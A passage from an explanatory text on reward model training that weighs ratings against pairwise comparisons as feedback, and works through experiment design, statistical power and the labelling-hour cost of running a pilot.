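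Developers should therefore use pilot data to pick the single form of feedback that works best for the model they plan to train. The HelpSteer2 team found ratings and comparisons about equally good for a model with 70 billion parameters. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same underlying samples with a range of base models and found that training on ratings worked much better than training on comparisons. Its comparison models used only which answer won, not how strongly it was preferred, which may explain part of the gap.

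A third arm should use both forms on a fixed schedule, to separate the benefit of having two forms from the benefit of choosing between them adaptively. Goldberger and Rudi tried such a schedule, with ratings for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second. Their adaptive method beat it in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%, though the difference was small in some settings.

The final evaluation should use a form of feedback that none of the arms trained on, since a reward model can do better when judged in its own form. If the arms used ratings and comparisons, experts could mark factual errors in the finished chatbot's answers, or users could try to complete a task with its help. Ranking four answers is so close to comparing that it would probably favour the arm with the most comparisons, even though it is technically a new form.

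Small gains are very hard to detect this way. Suppose a reward model's accuracy is 4 points below what it would reach with unlimited data, and doubling the data halves that gap. Then 5% more data improves accuracy by only 0.19 points. If two models disagree on 5% of test items, detecting a difference that size at two standard errors takes roughly 55,000 test judgements. That estimate leaves out differences between labellers and between training runs, which would make the test harder. A realistic test can confirm a 30% or 50% gain in efficiency, but not one that barely covers its costs.

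### What a 100-hour project has to gain

As an illustration, a team with 100 hours of labelling time might spend 5 of them on a pilot to test whether another form of feedback, or a mixture, yields more information per hour than its usual form. To make up for the pilot, the other 95 hours must yield as much information as 100 hours of the usual form would have, so the hourly rate must rise by 100/95 − 1, or about 5%. The required increase is larger if switching takes further time or money, and smaller if the pilot answers can be used for training.

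| Situation | Productive hours after the pilot | Gain in rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot answers are no use for training | 95 | 5.3% |
| Pilot answers are half as useful as normal ones | 95 | 2.6% |
| No use, and 3 more hours go on setup and instructions | 92 | 8.7% |
| The same, and switching takes 4% of the remaining time | 88.3 | 13.2% |

A pilot is only worthwhile if it changes what the team does. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance of finding a form of feedback with a 30% higher rate, and otherwise the team continues as before. The remaining 95 hours are then worth an average of 95 × 1.075, or about 102 hours at the original rate, slightly more than the 100 hours available without a pilot. If the chance were below about 18%, the pilot would lose time on average.

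In the last row's example, the team could instead use the best single form for 95 hours after the same pilot. Switching leaves only 88.3 productive hours, so it needs a rate about 8% higher to break even with that option. A 5-hour pilot alone would require a gain of 33% in a 20-hour project, but only 0.5% in a 1,000-hour project.
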